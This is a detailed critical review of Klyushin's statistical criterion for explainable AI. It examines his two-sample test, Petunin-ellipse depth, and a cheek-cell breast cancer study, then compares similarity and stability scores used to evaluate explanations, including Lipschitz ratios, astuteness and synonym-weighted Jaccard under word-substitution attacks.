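*Statistical concept of interpretable artificial intelligence*, which Klyushin published in February 2026, still describes the test as universal, meaning that it performs equally well for shifts in mean and changes in spread, and contrasts it with Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon. Klyushin's own simulation doesn't support this claim, since the sensitivity at sample size 20 is 0.53 for the shift and 0.30 for the change in spread. However, "equally well" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies which shift counts as equal to which change in spread.

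Independent studies give reason to doubt that any test could be universal. Rolke (2024), in *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data*, ran many simulations and found that no single method can be relied on, since a test may do well against one kind of difference and fail badly against another. He therefore chooses a small set of tests so that in every case he studied, at least one has good power. Lemeshko (2017) ranks several tests separately for different kinds of difference. He also warns that with limited samples, a test's behaviour can differ a lot from large-sample theory, which is a concern for a test whose guarantees hold only for large samples.

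The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a weak baseline. In *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025), which covers data with several features, it detected 53.8% of the differences on average, while the best method, an energy test based on the distances between points, detected 82.6%. *On asymptotic power of the new test for equality of two distributions* presents another recent test that, like the p-statistic, improves on Kolmogorov–Smirnov for differences in spread. It has considerably more power than the classical tests for these differences and roughly matches them for a shift in normal or Cauchy data.

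No independent benchmark seems to include the Klyushin–Petunin test. Running one would take little work, because Rolke provides software that compares a new two-sample test with established ones on up to 20 case studies. The software obtains p-values by shuffling, which would also remove the problem with the final interval. The comparison should include Kuiper's test, since it too compares the samples over intervals. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) gives a fast way to compute its p-values exactly. If Kuiper's test detects changes in spread as often as the p-statistic does, there is little reason to use the p-statistic's 780 overlapping intervals.

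## Typicality, diagnosis and the statistical criterion of explainability

Klyushin uses the two-sample test to set a standard for explainable AI. In 2023, he called a system explainable if its results satisfy the two statistical postulates, so that objects in the same class share a distribution and objects in different classes do not. The system must also allow an estimate of each case's statistical depth, a measure of how central the case is in its class. He presents this as an objective and universal criterion.

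Klyushin intends the postulates for the doctor and the depth for the patient. In his view, a patient can interpret the results if they include her individual risk. A test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, doesn't show this. If it is 95%, five in every 100 sick people get the wrong diagnosis, and she can't know whether she is one of them. Klyushin thinks every patient naturally asks, "What is the probability that I am really sick?" He answers by measuring how similar her sample is to those of known patients, and how typical it is of them.

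Doctors can already answer her question by combining the test's accuracy with how common the disease is. If 100 in 10,000 women have the disease and the test is right for 95% of both sick and healthy women, then 95 sick women and 495 healthy women will test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 16% chance of being ill. Depth does not account for how common the disease is.

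The criterion is also harder to apply than it sounds. One would presumably sort the patients by the classifier's answers and test pairs of them for homogeneity. With 68 women in one class and 62 in the other, there are 4,169 pairs within the classes and 4,216 between them. Even if the postulates held exactly, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly reject homogeneity for about 208 of the pairs within the classes. Klyushin doesn't say how many failures are acceptable, so two people could apply the criterion to the same results and disagree.

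Because the criterion depends only on results, two classifiers that give every patient the same diagnosis must get the same verdict, even if one is a short list of rules and the other is a huge neural network. This suits Klyushin's aim of testing black boxes without examining how they work. But the criterion measures only how well the classes fit the data, and does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier's reasoning. A completely false account of the network's reasoning would leave the verdict unchanged.

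### Statistical depth and the Petunin ellipse

Statisticians have many definitions of depth. For numbers on a line, the Tukey depth of a value is the number of values on whichever side has fewer, counting the value itself. In the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, the value 3 has depth 3 and the value 10 has depth 1. For points in a plane, convex hull peeling stretches an imaginary rubber band around them all, gives the lowest depth to those that touch it, removes them and repeats. The Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features. A case two standard deviations from the mean has a depth of 0.2.

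Klyushin lists four requirements for a measure of depth. Changing the coordinates, for example by using different units, must not change the depth. Depth must also be largest at the centre, fall steadily outwards, and approach zero far away.

His own choice relies on an ellipse that he names after Yuri Petunin, his co-author on the two-sample test. For points in a plane, the construction has five steps:

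1. Find the two points that are farthest apart and join them with a line *L*.
2. On each side of *L*, find the point farthest from it. Draw lines parallel to *L* through these points, and lines at right angles to *L* through its two ends. The four lines form a rectangle around all the points.
3. Shrink the rectangle along its longer side until it is a square, moving the points with it.
4. Measure each point's distance from the centre of the square, and draw a circle with the largest distance as its radius.
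5. Stretch everything back, which turns the circle into an ellipse.

Drawing a circle through every point in step 4, not just the outermost, gives nested ellipses with a common centre. Points on smaller ellipses are deeper. In higher dimensions, a box replaces the rectangle and a cube replaces the square.

### Checking the coverage

Klyushin states without proof that a new point from the same distribution falls inside the outermost ellipse with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of points. This probability reaches 0.95 at *n* = 39. On a line, the formula follows from Hill's assumption, because the range from the smallest value to the largest contains *n* − 1 of the *n* + 1 gaps. The argument fails in a plane because the same points also determine the ellipse's centre, direction and shape.

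An example with three points shows that the formula can fail. The ellipse passes through the corners of the rectangle, and its area is π times the area of the triangle that the points form. If the points are drawn uniformly from a disc, the triangle covers 35/(48π²) of the disc on average, or 7.4%. The ellipse's area therefore averages about 23% of the disc's, so on average it captures at most about 23% of new points, while the formula gives 50%.

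Three points are too few for a diagnosis, and the error should shrink as *n* grows. We can find a coverage guarantee for any continuous distribution by removing each of *n* + 1 points in turn and checking whether it lies outside the ellipse built from the rest. Removing a point changes the ellipse only if the point helped to define it. At most five points do: the two ends of *L*, the farthest point on each side of *L*, and the outermost point. So at most five of the *n* + 1 points can fall outside, and the coverage is at least (*n* − 4)/(*n* + 1). This guarantees 87.5% coverage with 39 points, and a 95% guarantee requires 99 points. The true coverage with 39 points may well be close to 95% for many distributions, which a short simulation could check.

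Even a correct formula would hold only on average, as Hill's assumption does. In one dimension, where the formula is exact, the range of 39 sampled values covers less than 90% of the distribution in about 9% of samples.

The ranking by depth has problems too. The two ends of *L* always share an ellipse, because the centre of the rectangle is equally far from both, so Klyushin is wrong that each ellipse passes through only one point. This tie is harmless, but the ranking also depends on the units, which is more serious because it breaks the first of his four requirements. For example, among the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 2), the first two are farthest apart and (1, 2) is the deepest. Measuring the second feature in units half as large changes the points to (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 4), so the last two are now farthest apart and (0, 0) is the deepest. A doctor who switched units could change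 which patient counts as most typical.

### The similarity space

The problem with units is less serious where Klyushin uses the ellipses. In the late 1990s, Duin, Pękalska and others proposed describing an object by its similarities to known objects instead of by its features. This helps when an object, such as a scrape of cells, has no natural feature vector. Once each patient is described by a list of similarities, methods for classifying points can be used again. In *Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Relational Discriminant Analysis of Malignancy-Associated Changes*, Klyushin, Boroday and colleagues (2017) applied this idea, together with ellipsoids and a measure of depth, to the DNA content of cheek cells.

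In the version that Klyushin published in 2026, the coordinates are average p-statistics. Suppose comparing a new patient's nuclear areas with those of three cancer patients gives p-statistics of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and comparing their optical densities gives 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The averages place her at the point (0.90, 0.75). Doing this for every woman gives one cloud of points for the cancer patients and another for the healthy women, each with its own Petunin ellipse. Both coordinates are p-statistics, so neither needs rescaling. According to Klyushin, the averages within a class show how varied its members are, and the averages between classes show which features separate them.

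Klyushin criticizes averaging over cells, but averaging over patients has the same drawback. If a cancer has two equally common forms, with a similarity of 0.9 between patients with the same form and 0.3 between patients with different forms, each cancer patient averages about 0.6. A healthy woman with a similarity of 0.6 to everyone in the cancer group gets the same coordinate, although no cancer patient resembles her closely. Keeping each woman's highest similarity as well as her average would distinguish the healthy woman from the cancer patients.

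### Cases in neither ellipse or in both

If a new case falls outside both ellipses or inside both, Klyushin adds it to each class in turn, rebuilds the ellipses, and assigns it to the class in which it is deeper. This is reasonable for a case inside both ellipses, since adding a point there usually changes little. However, the ranks should be divided by class size, because the twentieth point from the centre is relatively deeper in a large class than in a small one.

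The rule can fail badly for a case outside both ellipses. Let class A consist of the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0), and class B of (99, −2), (105, −2), (102, −4) and (103, −1). The new case is at (100, 0), about 2 units from its nearest neighbour in B and 97 units from its nearest neighbour in A. For each class with the new case added, the table lists the distances from the centre in step 4, from deepest to shallowest.

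| Point in class A | Distance | Point in class B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.94 | (103, −1) | 1.20 |
| **New case** | 1.00 | (99, −2) | 2.00 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | (105, −2) | 2.00 |
| (2, −1) | 1.39 | (102, −4) | 2.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.40 | **New case** | 2.40 |

The new case is joint second in A and last in B, so the rule assigns it to A. Adding this distant point moves the centre of A halfway towards it, to (50, 0), and the shrinking in step 3 then hides how far away it is. The same can happen with p-statistics between 0 and 1, because dividing all the coordinates by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Measuring the new case against ellipses built without it would avoid the error.

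A classifier could also leave a case undecided, as happened in earlier work on cheek cells. The method in *Computer-aided differential diagnosis of breast cancer and fibroadenomatosis* (2001) reached no decision for 43% of patients with fibroadenomatosis, a benign breast disease, and then called for more scrapes. Klyushin says that comparing depths eliminates this uncertainty and makes the classification more sensitive. But the comparison adds no new information about the patient, and if she resembles neither group, her doctor would be better off knowing that.

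### The breast cancer study

Klyushin and Maistrenko illustrate the criterion with a 2022 study by Andreichuk, Boroday, Golubeva and Klyushin. The study relies on the observation that normal cells elsewhere in the body can change when a person has a tumour. According to the 2023 account, the researchers took cheek scrapes from 130 women: 68 with breast cancer, 33 with fibroadenomatosis and 29 who were healthy. They stained the cells with the Feulgen method, which colours DNA, and took more than 20,000 photographs of nuclei through green, yellow and violet filters and without a filter.

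They reduced each photograph to its fractal dimension, a measure of how intricate the pattern of DNA is. The box-counting method counts the square boxes needed to cover the pattern, then halves their width and counts again. A straight line needs twice as many, which gives a dimension of 1, and a filled area needs four times as many, which gives a dimension of 2. A pattern that needs three times as many has a dimension of log 3/log 2, or about 1.58. Each woman is represented by a sample of about 50 fractal dimensions.

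The researchers assigned each woman the class of the other woman whose sample had the highest p-statistic with hers. The classes were cancer and control, with the control class combining healthy women and those with fibroadenomatosis. The researchers repeated the classification for 11 combinations of filter and colour channel, holding out 5%, 10% or 20% of the women, or one woman at a time, and combined the answers by voting. The best results came from greyscale images under the yellow and violet filters, with an accuracy of 99.28% and a specificity of 100%.

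The accuracy of 99.28% doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors among 130 women. One error would give 99.23%, while 99.28% would be 138 correct out of 139. The figure is most likely an average over repeated random splits, though this isn't stated in the 2023 account. The discrepancy is tiny, but a table counting the correct and incorrect diagnoses in each class would have resolved it.

It matters more that the researchers picked the best images after seeing the results. Suppose all 11 combinations had a true accuracy of 97% and made their errors independently. The chance that at least one of them made no more than one error on 130 women would be about two in three. But the errors must overlap, since the images show the same cells, so the effect is probably smaller. Choosing the best of 11 could easily make a good method seem almost free of errors, though it couldn't make a useless one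 look nearly perfect.

The sample is also too small to establish a specificity of 100%. With no false alarms among 62 women, the true specificity could still be as low as about 95%. This hardly matters for diagnosis in a hospital where half the patients have cancer. But if one woman in 100 had cancer in a screening program, a specificity of 95% would mean that more than four in five positive results were false alarms.

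None of the reported figures comes from a new group of patients at another clinic. Klyushin and Maistrenko warn that the method might be less accurate in other parts of the world, which is a good reason to test it there. They also claim that the method can diagnose any type of cancer, but the only cancer in their study is breast cancer. If other cancers change cheek cells in the same way, a doctor couldn't tell from a positive result which cancer to look for.

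Earlier results from the same line of research were less impressive. Klyushin, Petunin and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of malignancy-associated DNA changes in the nuclei of buccal epithelium*, reported a specificity of 90.91%. Their sensitivity was 94.29% without a subgroup they label IDLC, but 71.42% with it, so the method must have missed well over a quarter of that subgroup. *Analysis of malignancy-associated DNA changes in interphase nuclei of buccal epithelium* (2004) gives a sensitivity between 80.5% and 96.8% for a criterion based on the optical density of DNA. The fractal dimension may be a better feature, but given the 2002 result, it is more cautious to expect a specificity of about 91% than 100%.

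Many of the people who developed the method also tested it. *Computer-Aided Cytogenetic Method Of Cancer Diagnosis* (Andrushkiw, Boroday and colleagues, 2009) is a US patent application for a related technique, with Klyushin and Petunin among the inventors. This is not improper, but it adds to the case for an independent trial.

### The comparison with a neural network

Klyushin and Maistrenko also trained neural networks to make the diagnosis. The best one began with a convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in its input. The table gives their results.

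| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Network without a convolutional layer | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Network with a convolutional layer | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The column headings may be wrong. Klyushin and Maistrenko gloss sensitivity as "precision" and specificity as "recall", but recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of positive results that are correct. Judging by the reported values, the English words seem to be the right ones. If the network classified each of the 130 women once, no number of correct answers among the 62 controls would give a specificity that rounds to 0.91. But detecting 62 of the 68 cancers with 4 false alarms would give a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.94. The specificity would then be 58/62, or 0.94. This isn't conclusive, since Klyushin and Maistrenko may have tested the network on only part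 of the data or averaged several runs.

Whatever the headings mean, the network and the nearest-neighbour method received different information. The researchers calculated the network's fractal dimensions from the Hurst exponent, which measures whether an increase in a series tends to follow another increase. To turn a photograph into a series, they used a Hilbert curve, a path that visits every pixel while mostly keeping neighbouring pixels close together. *Diagnosis of Breast Cancer by Malignant Changes in Buccal Epithelium* (Klyushin, Golubeva and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses this approach. The network also received quantiles of each sample, while the nearest-neighbour method compared whole samples. The gap between the two methods could therefore come from the feature, the format or the classifier. Running both on the same measurements and splits would show which.

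Klyushin and Maistrenko consider the two methods comparable in accuracy but rate the network as less explainable, because it provides only overall accuracy and not a particular patient's risk. This rating is hard to reconcile with their criterion. On any patients to whom the two methods give the same diagnosis, the results satisfy the postulates equally well. The paper's measure of individual risk, the p-statistic between a patient and her nearest neighbour, doesn't depend on the classifier either, so a doctor could report it beside the network's diagnosis. The nearest-neighbour method does have an advantage in explainability, since it can identify the earlier patient who determined the diagnosis, but the criterion doesn't measure this.

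### Typicality and risk

Klyushin argues that a patient whose features are deeper in the cancer group is more likely to be ill, though not more seriously ill. A simple model shows that the claim about likelihood is false. In this model, a measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in healthy women and 2 in women with cancer. The table uses the Mahalanobis depth to compare a woman who scores 2 with one who scores 4. Its last two columns give the probability that each has cancer, depending on how common cancer is among the women tested.

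| Score | Depth in cancer group | Depth in healthy group | Cancer, if half have it | Cancer, if 1 in 100 have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 99.8% | 80% |

The woman who scores 4 is much less typical of cancer patients than the woman who scores 2, but far more likely to have cancer, because hardly any healthy woman has such a score. Comparing each woman's depth in the two groups doesn't correct the error, since the ratio is 5 for the woman who scores 2 and only 3.4 for the woman who scores 4.

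Real patients may well follow this pattern. Lozovskaya, Polishchuk and Kolupaeva found in *Electrokinetic Characteristics of Nuclei in Buccal Epithelium* that changes in the cheek cells of breast cancer patients were most pronounced in grade III cancer with metastases. If most of the cancer group had milder disease, the most severe cases would be at the group's edge, where depth is low, although their diagnosis should be the clearest.

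In the breast cancer study, Klyushin and Maistrenko use "depth" for the p-statistic between a patient and the nearest neighbour, but this doesn't meet their own definition of depth, which relies on ellipses. A high value doesn't mean that the patient is near the centre of the group, since two very unusual patients who resemble each other would both score highly. The number is still useful to a doctor, because a low value is a warning that the database contains nobody like the patient.

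To turn either number into a risk, somebody would have to calibrate it so that about 80% of patients with a stated risk of 80% turn out to have cancer. Klyushin suggests using the number of the ellipse a case lies on to estimate the probability that the case belongs to a class, with a confidence interval for the estimate. But even a narrow interval doesn't help if the quantity being estimated is the wrong one. Calibration requires following new patients whose diagnosis is unknown at the time of the test, and the proportion of them with cancer has to be realistic.

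### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A system can satisfy both postulates because of a mistake in the laboratory. Suppose technicians stained all the cancer patients' cells in one week and the controls' cells in another, with a slightly stronger dye. The stronger dye could change the fractal dimension of every control photograph. Samples would then look similar only to others from the same week, so the results would pass the criterion although they had nothing to do with cancer. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test set's cells were stained in the same two weeks.

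Klyushin sensibly includes a separate check on the data to catch flaws of this kind, but the need for it implies that an explanation can satisfy the postulates and still not be trustworthy. It is unclear from the 2023 account of the study whether technicians stained cancer and control samples together, or whether they knew which were which. A simple safeguard would be to mix both groups in every batch and test the classifier on batches not used to train it.

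The criterion can also reject a good system, because members of a class often differ. The study's control group is probably an example, since it combines women with fibroadenomatosis and healthy women. The original hypothesis was that fractal dimensions are distributed differently in these two groups and in women with cancer. If so, the members of the control group do not share a distribution, which violates the second postulate.

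A nearest-neighbour classifier can still be accurate in this situation, since each woman needs only one good match. If any two cancer patients had a 5% chance of having similar samples, and these chances were independent, a patient would have a 97% chance of resembling at least one of the other 67. So the high accuracy is not evidence that the cancer patients share a distribution. Klyushin and Maistrenko plot each woman's similarity to her nearest neighbour and describe the groups as compact, but nearest neighbours would look similar even in a very mixed group. Plotting the p-statistics for all pairs would be a fairer test.

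A test of exact equality rejects almost every pair once the samples are large enough. A clinic that photographed many more cells per patient could therefore find that its classifier was no longer "explainable", even though its diagnoses were the same or better.

### Objectivity, biology and common sense

Klyushin defends his approach mainly on the grounds that it is objective, because it relies on measured homogeneity and depth instead of expert opinion. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same data does get the same number. But people still choose the feature, the width of the intervals, the definition of depth and the class boundaries, and some of these choices change the answer. Doctors also supply the known diagnoses that everything is measured against.

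He also argues that the features have a biological basis. The researchers chose chromatin structure based on earlier research, rather than having the algorithm search through thousands of arbitrary features. Klyushin and Maistrenko conclude that the method uses causal relationships and will generalize to new patients. The biological reasoning makes the result more plausible, and the findings of Lozovskaya and colleagues, which used a different kind of measurement, give it some support. However, the stain or the focus of the microscope can still affect a biologically chosen feature, and the two best image types were selected from 11 for their accuracy, not for biological reasons. A causal claim would need more direct evidence, for example that the changes fade after successful treatment.

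In the 2026 paper, Klyushin emphasizes common sense, pointing out that a doctor may know nothing about tests of homogeneity and a mathematician may know nothing about condensed chromatin, but both understand what it means for a case to be typical. This makes depth attractive as an explanation, because a sentence like "your cells look like those of most patients with this disease" can be understood without mathematics.

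But people may take it to mean "you probably have this disease". Klyushin draws that inference himself, and it fails in the example above. Finding out whether people do would take an experiment, and neither he nor his colleagues report showing a depth score to a doctor or a patient. For the psychology of explanation, he relies on an analysis by David Broniatowski. According to Klyushin's summary, Broniatowski concludes that researchers still poorly understand how far a system can automatically provide the kind of interpretation users need. An experiment could give three groups of doctors the same set of diagnoses, some of them wrong. One group would also see the classifier's overall accuracy, another the depth of each case, and the third a calibrated probability. If depth works as Klyushin hopes, the doctors who see it should be better at telling which diagnoses to doubt than those who see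 only the overall accuracy.

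## Scoring explanations by their similarity to other explanations

Klyushin's criterion compares patients rather than the explanations a method gives for them. Most similarity scores in explainable AI compare two explanations directly, and they differ in where the second one comes from. Comparing explanations of nearby inputs measures stability, and comparing different methods' explanations of the same input measures agreement. Researchers can also recompute an explanation on resampled data to see how much of it is due to chance, or compare it with a person's reasons to measure plausibility. Each comparison needs a rule for turning two explanations into a number, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

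### Two explanations and seven scores

Suppose two methods explain the same cancer diagnosis using four features: nuclear area, optical density, perimeter and texture. The first method gives the attributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and the second gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The first ranks area highest and the second ranks density highest, but both rank these two features above perimeter and texture.

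Rank correlation ignores the attributions' sizes and compares their order. Spearman's version is

ρ = Σ (*r*ₖ − *r̄*)(*r*′ₖ − *r̄*) / √( Σ (*r*ₖ − *r̄*)² · Σ (*r*′ₖ − *r̄*)² ),

where *r*ₖ and *r*′ₖ are the ranks of feature *k* in the two explanations and *r̄* is the average rank. Tied features share a rank, so the ranks here are (1, 2, 3.5, 3.5) and (2, 1, 3.5, 3.5), and ρ is 3.5/4.5, or 0.78.

Top-*k* overlap compares only the *k* most important features in each explanation. If *T*ₖ and *T*′ₖ are these two sets, the overlap is |*T*ₖ ∩ *T*′ₖ| / *k*. A stricter variant, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations.

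For saliency maps, a common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + *C*₁)(2*v* + *C*₂) / ( (μ² + μ′² + *C*₁)(σ² + σ′² + *C*₂) ).

The means are μ and μ′, the variances are σ² and σ′², and the covariance is *v*. The small constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ keep the ratio stable when the other terms are near zero. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses this ratio to compare maps before and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision.

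The table gives similarity scores for the two explanations. Its last column gives the average score after randomly shuffling the values of one of them. The SSIM scores treat the four features as a single image patch, with the constants set to zero.

| Score | The two explanations | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.64 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.78 | 0 |
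| SSIM | 0.64 | 0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0.25 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two explanations contradict each other if a doctor wants to know the most important feature, but agree if the doctor wants to know the two most important. Neither score is wrong, but reporting only one means choosing which of these questions matters.

The last column shows why a score needs a baseline. Shuffled values already reach a cosine of 0.69 because all the attributions are positive, so a score of 0.89 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects the cosine for the opposite reason, that random vectors with many dimensions have a cosine near zero. That is true of attributions with both signs, but two maps whose pixels take random values between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, however many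 pixels there are. Comparing each score with its shuffled average accounts for both cases.

Scores based on values can also contradict scores based on ranks. Suppose the true importances of three features are (0.40, 0.33, 0.27). An explanation of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has the right order and a Spearman correlation of 1, while (0.27, 0.33, 0.40) has the reverse order and a correlation of −1. Yet the second explanation has the higher cosine similarity, 0.95 against 0.74. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations* (2023) gives a similar case and suggests rank-based scores for tables of features and perhaps cosine similarity for text and images, but calls the best choice an open question. In practice too, *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) found very different patterns when it compared explanations of models used in course design by overlap among the top ten features and by Spearman correlation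 over all features.

### Explanations of nearby inputs

The usual measure of stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, take the largest such ratio near the input:

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖, over all *x′* within a distance ε of *x*.

This is a local Lipschitz ratio, named after Lipschitz functions, whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. The two explanations in the table are 0.28 apart, so if their inputs were 0.1 apart, the ratio would be 2.8. When small artificial changes make no sense, as with yes-or-no features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum ratio over real cases in the test data.

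They tested seven attribution methods with ε = 0.1, using an automated search for the worst nearby input. In one case, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were very different. Methods that perturb the input were less stable than methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. The perturbation methods included SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. The search used only 40 evaluations for these two and 200 for the others. A shorter search tends to find a milder worst case, so the smaller number of evaluations can't explain why LIME and SHAP looked less stable.

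Randomness might explain part of LIME's high ratio. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so it can give two different explanations for the same input. If randomness alone makes two explanations differ by 0.05 and the search compares inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio is about 50 even if the average explanation hasn't changed. The measure therefore mixes continuity with consistency between runs. Averaging several runs at each point would help separate the two.

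The ratio also depends on scale, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. Dividing every attribution by ten divides the ratio by ten, even though the explanation still ranks the features identically. Some methods return probabilities and others return slopes, so comparing their ratios without a common scale is weak evidence of which is more stable.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad, either. The output of the model *f*(*x*) = sin(20*x*)/20 always stays between −0.05 and 0.05. It is zero at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.157, but the slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so an explanation that reports the slope correctly has to reverse its sign. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging the model may want to see such quirks, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation restricted to what the model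 uses consistently.

### Stability as a probability

A single bad neighbour determines the maximum. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use a probability instead, which they call astuteness:

*A* = P( ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ ≤ κ ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ), given that ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *r*.

Both inputs come at random from the data. If 90 of 100 nearby pairs satisfy the inequality, astuteness is 0.9.

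They prove that smooth models have stable explanations. SHAP defines a feature's attribution as a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to each subset of the other features. Each change is a difference between two predictions. If predictions change by at most *L* times the distance between inputs, moving from *x* to *x′* shifts each prediction by at most *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖, and so shifts the attribution by at most twice that. Combining the attributions of all *d* features multiplies this bound by at most √*d*, which gives κ = 2*L*√*d*.

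With 100 features κ is 20*L*, so the guarantee allows explanations to change far more than predictions do. It also requires the model to be smooth on inputs with features removed, and these inputs may look unlike anything in the training data. Khan and colleagues limited how sharply a network's output could change and found that all three methods they tested became more stable. This improves the explanations by changing the model, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the limit reduces accuracy.

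They also report the astuteness of SHAP and LIME for two models on four data sets, along with a faithfulness score based on perturbing the top-ranked features. In these eight comparisons, the more astute method was more faithful twice, less faithful five times, and equally faithful once. Eight comparisons are too few to show that stability harms faithfulness, and the difference in scale between methods also affects astuteness. But the results don't support using stability as a substitute for faithfulness, and Khan and colleagues warn that robustness can conflict with correctness.

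### When the words change

Text creates a special problem, because a small change to the input replaces one word with another. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives the example of a patient who writes "I've been feeling really sick" and is "worried" about a rash. An attack program changes this to "real sickly" and "alarmed". The explanation of the original text ranks the words in this order: rash, body, worried, really, sick, feeling, over. The explanation of the changed text ranks them differently: body, rash, alarmed, feeling, sickly, over, real.

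The Jaccard index is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both, here 4/10, or 0.40. It would be 0.40 even if the ranking had stayed the same, because "worried" can't appear in the explanation of a text that no longer contains it. The experimenter's change to the input therefore lowers the explanation's score.

Burger's solution is to pair each replaced word with its substitute and give partial credit for how close they are in meaning. The weighted Jaccard index is

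*J* = Σ *syn*(*a*, *b*) / (number of different words),

where the sum runs over the pairs, *syn* is between 0 and 1, and an unchanged word counts as 1. Burger recommends subtracting the number of replaced pairs from the denominator, so that perfect synonyms don't count as two different words. His published score for the rash example, 0.64, seems to omit this step. It fits an average synonymity of about 0.8 with a denominator of 10, and the corrected denominator of 7 would give 0.91.

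To test the weighting, Burger attacked LIME explanations for two text classifiers, one trained on tweets and the other on descriptions of symptoms. Each attack replaced words with synonyms until the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below one of four thresholds between 30% and 60%. He generated 50 attacks for each score and threshold, or 1,200 per data set, then rescored the results with synonym weighting. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the thresholds. The footrule adds up how far each word moves in the ranking, and rank-biased overlap averages the overlap at every depth of the list, with more weight on the top.

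| Score | Tweets: standard | Tweets: weighted | Symptoms: standard | Symptoms: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 98% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, top-heavy | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| Rank-biased overlap, more even | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

Burger concludes that earlier studies may have greatly exaggerated how unstable text explanations are. The standard scores do seem too harsh, but the fall from 54% to 1% overstates how harsh they are, because the attacks stopped soon after they crossed the threshold. Successful attacks on tweets at the 50% threshold, for instance, ended at an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46, so a modest bonus for synonyms was enough to raise nearly all of them back above it. An attacker who targeted the weighted score would have kept going, and would probably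 have succeeded more often. Burger did not run this test because it would have taken over a month of computing, and lists it as future work.

The success rate also depends on where the synonyms come from. The figures in the table use word embeddings, which give even unrelated words some similarity. With a thesaurus, where two words either are synonyms or aren't, the weighted Jaccard success rate was 34% for tweets and 28% for symptoms. A rate of 34% leads to a quite different conclusion about LIME than a rate of 1%, though Burger considers the choice of method unimportant. Pairing the original words with random substitutes would show how much of the bonus is unrelated to meaning.

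The row for Kendall's tau needs a correction. Kendall's measure counts pairs of items that the two lists put in opposite orders. Burger's formula counts positions at which the lists have different words, so moving a single word from the bottom to the top can reduce the similarity to zero. His formula gives the rash example a score of 0. If each substitute is treated as the original word, 16 of the 21 pairs in that example keep their order, which gives a tau of 0.52. His conclusion that the measure is unsuitable for this purpose therefore applies to his formula, not to Kendall's tau.

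### The constant explanation

The method in the earlier example, which returns the same explanation for every input, has a Lipschitz ratio of zero and an astuteness of 1, the best possible scores. Two such methods with the same output would also agree perfectly, and resampling the data would never change that output.

Real methods can approach this extreme gradually. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise, so doubling the noise halves the constant. With enough noise, the explanation hardly depends on the input, and its stability is no longer evidence of anything useful.

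A rule against constant explanations wouldn't work, because they are sometimes correct. In a linear model such as *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the slopes are 3 and 1 for every input. A test has to involve the model to tell this case from a useless constant explanation.

One such test is infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change. For example, suppose a model returns the larger of two features. At (3, 1), lowering the first feature by 1 lowers the output by 1, and lowering the second does nothing, so the correct attributions are (1, 0). At (1, 3), they are (0, 1). A constant explanation of (0.5, 0.5) is off by 0.5 for each of these changes, so its infidelity is 0.25, while the correct explanations score zero.

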